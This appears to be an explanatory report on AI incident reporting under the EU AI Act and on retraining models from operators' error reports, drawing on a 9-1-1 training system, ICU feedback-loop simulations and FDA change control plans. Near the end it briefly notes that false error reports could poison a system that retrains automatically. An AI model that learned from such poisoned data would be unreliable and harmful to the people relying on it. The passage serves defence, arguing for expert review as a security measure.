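The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

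| Provision | Annex III uses, such as hiring and benefits | AI in Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, providers' monitoring | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
| Article 73, serious incidents | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |

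Articles 72 and 73 are outside Chapter III, and *Article 113* of the EU AI Act gives them no date of their own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also shows the general date as unchanged. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. A provider could argue that until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk and there is nothing to report.

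The rule for existing systems strengthens that argument. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The bans on certain AI practices still apply. A hiring tool on sale today therefore seems to fall outside Articles 72 and 73, regardless of when those articles formally start to apply. The Omnibus doesn't address the conflict directly, and a court might read the provisions differently.

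Even after December 2027, an employer could keep buying an older tool without these duties if its design stayed the same. A supplier might therefore hesitate to make a large repair, because a significant change would bring the tool under the Act. However, if a benefits office uses a high-risk system designed for public authorities, the office and the system's provider must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed.

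The Omnibus also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. The guidance could include a standard form for deployers' error reports, which neither Article 26 nor Article 72 provides.

### Ten incidents, judged singly and together

A clear legal trigger can still miss important incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens. They wrote eight criteria of their own, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and did not test Article 73 itself. The criteria sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that merit a warning ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard").

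The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at different times and at which step each incident would qualify. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. Five incidents ended in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard".

The criteria worked well for severe events with a clear beginning, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the threshold of 4. The incident qualified only because another criterion grouped cases with a common cause.

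They found no such grouping rule in the AI Act's system for serious incidents. The omission matters more under the Commission's "large scale" test, because someone has to add up the cases before an infringement counts, and the draft doesn't assign that job to anyone. In the hiring example, each rejected applicant would have seen only their own rejection, which would have looked ordinary.

Gomez and colleagues chose the test's incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. On their more precise severity scales, the Grok incident scored below 4 in every category of harm, so its escalation depended partly on their judgement of the total. They also criticise the Act for mostly requiring harm before a report. That is fair for serious incidents, but they overlook the risk trigger in Article 26, which a deployer can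 meet by combining cases before it has confirmed any harm.

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance levels for harm that continues without a clear start or end. Regulators and companies would agree on categories of harm, monitor how often each occurs, and escalate when the rate passes a set limit or rises unusually. Banks already do this with fraud losses.

Suppose recruiters across all of a supplier's customers flag two in every 1,000 scores, and the tool scores a million CVs a year. They would raise about 38 flags a week. If the flags are independent, chance alone would very rarely produce more than 60 in a week, so an alert above that number could catch a bad update quickly.

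It would miss the maternity-leave fault if the fault had existed since launch, because those flags would already be part of the normal rate. Counting flags by reason and auditing a sample of unflagged scores would help. A tolerance also shouldn't be an excuse to ignore discrimination below the limit. Gomez and colleagues add that reliable baselines will need far more data than existing incident records contain, probably pooled across developers.

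### The case against more reports

More sensitive triggers could send the authorities more reports than they can handle. In its draft, the European Commission defends limiting reports to serious incidents as a way to filter out information that requires no action. American aviation lends this worry some support, because the NTSB thought most reports of collision advisories were not worth a closer look. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that key terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague. This could lead cautious companies to report everything and others to report almost nothing.

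Companies may also have to report the same event several times. A failure in a bank's credit-scoring system might fall under both the AI Act and DORA, the EU's rules on IT failures in finance. If the failure exposed personal data, the bank might also have to notify the data-protection authority.

Article 73 removes some of this duplication. If providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomes this as a way to avoid redundant bureaucracy. Makers of lifts and toys may still have to report the same incident twice, and the Commission has promised to clarify this overlap.

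The limit can split the evidence about one fault. Suppose software that reads scans misses tumours, and does so more often in one ethnic group. The maker would report the injuries under the device rules and the discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to different authorities. In that case, each authority might underestimate the problem unless they compared reports about the same product and version.

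Grouping cases by cause would reduce the number of reports without raising the threshold. DORA already requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, the supermarket chain would send one report about 40 applicants, and the supplier could add the cases from its other customers.

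## Retraining on operators' reports

A supplier that receives error reports has to decide which ones to believe before it changes the system. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes how an emergency call centre in Nashville, Tennessee, made that decision. New call-takers there practise with an AI system that plays the caller and then marks them against the centre's 1,651 protocol requirements. Because the system grades them, trainees have a personal reason to dispute its output, unlike a nurse who receives a doubtful sepsis alert.

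### Complaints that blamed the system for the trainee's mistake

Trainees can report an error during or after a session. The software then gathers the recording, the activity log and the reasons for the disputed mark. Quality-assurance staff, who know the protocols but don't build the software, compare this evidence with the centre's standards and decide whether the system was wrong. Developers act only after this check and fix critical problems in weekly rounds.

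In 28.24 percent of the error reports, the evidence showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address. On the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or checking the cross-streets. If developers had believed the complaint and relaxed the rule, the system would have passed trainees who skipped the check.

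The analysis covers 114 trainees and 1,120 completed sessions. Chen and Ma write that the pattern persisted across experience levels, but it varied with the complexity of the scenario. They measured complexity by adding the number of departments involved, the number of caller traits such as age or distress, and the number of required steps divided by the average of 15.6. In 940 longer sessions, each extra point of complexity was associated with a drop of 6.7 percentage points in trainees' scores and a rise of 2.6 points in the rate at which they wrongly blamed the AI.

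Chen and Ma attribute these complaints to stress, reasoning that experience would have reduced them if misunderstanding were the cause. The address complaint may have a simpler cause, since the trainee may have thought that asking for an address counted as verifying it. A clearer note beside the mark might have prevented that complaint.

About 72 percent of reports were not of this kind, so the centre had good reason to investigate complaints. In a test on 1,244 real calls, the system's assessments agreed with experts' between 94.3 and 95.9 percent of the time. If it were equally reliable on each of the 15.6 steps in an average protocol, it would mark six to nine steps wrongly in every ten sessions. Chen and Ma did not run the system without the expert check, so their claim about the damage unchecked reports would have done is a prediction.

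### From a confirmed report to a new version

Suppose a hospital uses software that highlights possible bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist reports that the software marked a harmless calcium deposit as fresh blood, and a reviewer agrees. The supplier then has eight things to do.

1. Reproduce the fault. An engineer runs the saved scan through the same version of the software. If the mark doesn't reappear, the cause may be something that the log did not record.
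2. Find the cause. The engineer changes one thing at a time, trying other scans from the same machine and then other patients with calcium deposits.
3. Choose the repair. If the scanner exports images on an unexpected brightness scale, the data feed needs fixing. If someone set the alarm threshold too low, that rule needs changing. If the display makes a 30 percent probability look like a diagnosis, the interface is at fault. The model needs retraining only if it confuses calcium with blood.
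4. Label the case and others like it. Two radiologists who have seen neither the software's mark nor the complaint record what each scan shows, and a third settles disagreements. They should include real bleeds that resemble deposits, because a model that trains only on its false alarms may learn to dismiss both.
5. Retrain the model on the new cases together with the old ones.
6. Test it on scans kept out of training. Old cases show whether the model has lost an ability it had, and deposits in other patients show whether it has learned more than one scan.
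7. Release the new version to a few hospitals first, with a way to return to the previous one.
8. Tell the radiologist what the reviewers found and which version contains the repair, and tell the other users what has changed.

The radiologist can correct the scan report in a minute, while these steps may take months and involve people who never see the patient. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's correction "real-time oversight" and the slower steps "systemic oversight". They add a third layer, in which a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that a supplier retrain its model.

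### When retraining is the wrong repair

Retraining can hide a fault in the data. Suppose Allegheny County had retrained its risk model on live data while the software was still replacing family histories with zeros. The model would have learned that families without a recorded history were often at high risk, because the software had lost many of their histories. Once someone fixed the software, the model would have overestimated the risk for families who really had no history.

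Retraining is also a clumsy way to fix a rule that people can read, such as the one behind the hospital alerts that left out carvedilol. The Nashville developers designed their system so that most faults would be in parts people can read. The language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and written rules combine the answers into a mark. When a mark is wrong, a developer can trace it to one rule or question and correct that part.

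Sometimes the output is right but people respond badly to it. Early versions of the Nashville system listed everything a trainee had missed. After the developers added what the trainee had done well, people completed 89 percent of sessions in the hardest scenarios, up from 76 percent, although the scenarios were no easier. Nobody tested the old and new feedback side by side, so other changes in the same months may have contributed.

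If competent experts disagree about the right answer, developers have no reliable label to train on. Developers who have only two or three examples of a fault also can't hold enough back to test the repair.

### Two hundred true reports and 190 false ones

A numerical example shows the value of checking reports. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no suggestions, 500 of them wrong. Operators report 200 of the wrong suggestions and also 190 correct ones. A developer wants to train the next model on these 10,000 cases and needs a label for each, which is the answer the model should learn.

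The developer could believe every report and treat silence as agreement. Reversing the reported suggestions would correct 200 labels and make 190 correct ones wrong. The 300 errors that nobody reported would remain, for a total of 490 wrong labels. Using the system's own suggestions as labels would have left 500 wrong, so the 390 reports would have improved the data by ten labels.

| How the developer uses the reports | Wrong labels out of 10,000 |
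|---|---|
| Ignores them | 500 |
| Believes all of them | 490 |
| Accepts those that pass a review with 90 percent accuracy | 339 |
| Accepts those that pass a perfect review | 300 |

With yes-or-no suggestions, unchecked reports improve the labels only if more than half of the reports are right. But as the earlier threshold example showed, an operator can sensibly report a suggestion with a 25 percent chance of being wrong, because a reviewer will check it. An organisation that encouraged staff to report every doubt and then trained on the reports without review could easily make its model worse.

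The total number of wrong labels also doesn't show how they are distributed. A model may be little affected by 190 mistakes scattered at random, but the same number about one rule could teach it the opposite of that rule. In Nashville, accepting every complaint would probably have loosened the marking most in the hardest scenarios.

Even a perfect review of the reports would miss the 300 unreported errors, but a random audit can estimate how many there are. If reviewers check 400 of the 9,610 unreported cases at random, they should find about 12 errors, since 300 out of 9,610 is 3.1 percent. Scaling that up to all the unreported cases suggests about 288 unreported errors, which would mean that operators reported roughly 41 percent of all errors. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 150 to 500 unreported errors.

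Correcting 12 labels hardly improves the training data, but the audit is useful because it estimates how many errors the operators miss and finds errors that looked plausible to them. Auditors should judge each case before they see the system's suggestion, or they may accept the same errors.

### Records that agree with the model's mistakes

An audit works only if someone can still establish the right answer. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which this is impossible. A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

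The researchers simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10 percent of patients had died. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the recorded outcome to death. They did this every time to represent doctors who trusted the model completely, or less often to represent doctors with some doubts. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

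In one experiment, the first model wrongly predicted death for 20 percent of survivors. Among 10,000 such patients, 1,000 would really have died, and if users trusted the model completely, they would add 1,800 false deaths to the records. Over about 50 updates, the false-positive rate (the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death) kept rising. The AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for hospital alerts, stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a developer who watched only the AUC would have missed the increase in false predictions of death.

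The team also ran the simulation year by year. A model not updated since 1997 did much worse than one updated on the true outcomes, but better than one updated on the altered ones. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed the model less often, and when each update used all the past data instead of only the latest year's. The best remedy the researchers tried was to exclude from each update every patient the model had predicted would die.

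A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), added data on incomes and credit risk and compared neural networks of different sizes. With a starting false-positive rate of 20 percent, larger networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent small updates did no more harm than a few large ones if the developers kept all the earlier data, but they did more harm if the developers kept only a moving window of recent cases.

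Software was poor at finding the corrupted labels, and none of the three methods tested did better than chance on the credit data. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. Developers could then leave out cases where the prediction seemed unreliable. This is a random audit done before the model can influence the outcome.

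Both studies simulated a worst case. In most of the experiments, every false prediction of death came true, whereas real doctors reject some predictions and some patients survive the wrong care.

Correct predictions can also distort the records. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that when a risk score already guides treatment, the score that replaces it can be miscalibrated. If a correct warning leads doctors to treat a patient, who then recovers, the record makes the patient look low-risk, and a model trained on it may fail to warn about the next such patient. An operator who judged the warning by the patient's outcome would also wrongly report it as an error.

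### What has changed since those simulations

Adam and colleagues worked with small models that a hospital could retrain on its own records. The Nashville system uses large commercial language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which a call centre would not normally retrain. The system's developers can put corrections into the rules and instructions around the model, where a mistaken correction is much easier to find and undo. In Nashville, an expert also compares each complaint with a recording, whereas Adam and colleagues' simulated models learned from outcomes that nobody had checked.

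Systems that keep learning on their own after release remain risky. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025), a paper on medical ethics, warns that such a system can overwrite what it learned earlier and suddenly perform badly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It is also more exposed to sabotage, because false data fed to a learning model could affect all its later outputs, whereas tampering with the input to a fixed model affects only one. If a system retrained automatically on error reports, a few people could sabotage it by filing false ones, so expert review of the reports is also a security measure.

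Recent studies cover how to check reports better than they cover what happens after retraining. Neither Chen and Ma nor Gaube and colleagues measure whether a model gives better advice after developers retrain it on confirmed reports.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA application for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe certain changes in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each.

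According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should list the specific changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. The 2025 edition keeps these three parts. The maker of the brain-scan software could plan to retrain it on new scans so that it mistakes fewer calcium deposits for blood. The maker couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

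Under the 2024 text, the maker should explain how it will collect new cases that represent the patients the device is for, and should keep the test data inaccessible to the people training the model. If doctors' readings serve as the correct answers, the plan should include a protocol for obtaining them. A single radiologist's unreviewed complaint would be a weak basis for a label under such a protocol. The plan should also name what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or drift in the data. A maker could reasonably add a threshold number of confirmed reports about the same fault as another trigger.

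The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to miss one more bleed in a hundred than the version before it, the fifth update could miss five more than the device the FDA first reviewed. The maker sets the pass mark before testing. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the cause, it must record the failure and keep the change out of the product. When the maker releases an update, it should tell users how performance differs and describe any known problems the update addresses.

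These are recommendations, and a maker can propose another approach that meets the law. A bigger limitation is that a plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, while error reports are most valuable when they reveal unexpected faults. Fixing such a fault may still require a new application, and changing the plan itself generally does.

Plans also apply only to medical devices. A hospital buying other AI tools, such as scribes, could write similar testing terms into the contract. The rules may change for devices that use generative AI, since the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

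### How often to release a new version

Delaying an update leaves a known fault in use, and without updates a model gradually becomes outdated as patients and practice change. Adam and colleagues' results weaken one objection to frequent updates, since update frequency made little difference when developers kept the old data. The stronger objection is that operators have to relearn the system's faults when it changes.

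*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, a Microsoft paper, warns that updates meant to improve a model can introduce new errors, and that developers usually judge updates by average performance, which hides these errors.

 

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of an online image-recognition service whose update causes faults in other companies' software that relies on it.

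The effect on operators can cancel out a real improvement. In the label example, the system made 500 errors. Suppose operators rejected the 200 they reported and let 300 through. A new version corrects 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones, 400 in total. Operators still catch 80 of the 200 familiar errors (40 percent), but only 20 of the 200 unfamiliar ones (10 percent), so 300 errors again get through. Once operators recognise the new errors as well as the old, that number falls to 240. If the supplier releases another version before then, that reduction may never happen.

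It makes sense to group repairs for ordinary faults into releases, perhaps every few months, and to switch off a dangerous function immediately instead of rushing out a new model. Before each release, the supplier should run the old and new versions on the same cases and list those that only the new version gets wrong. Operators need examples from that list more than they need the new version's average accuracy.

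The hospital should also repeat its random audit soon after an update, because a drop in error reports may only mean that operators don't yet recognise the new version's errors.
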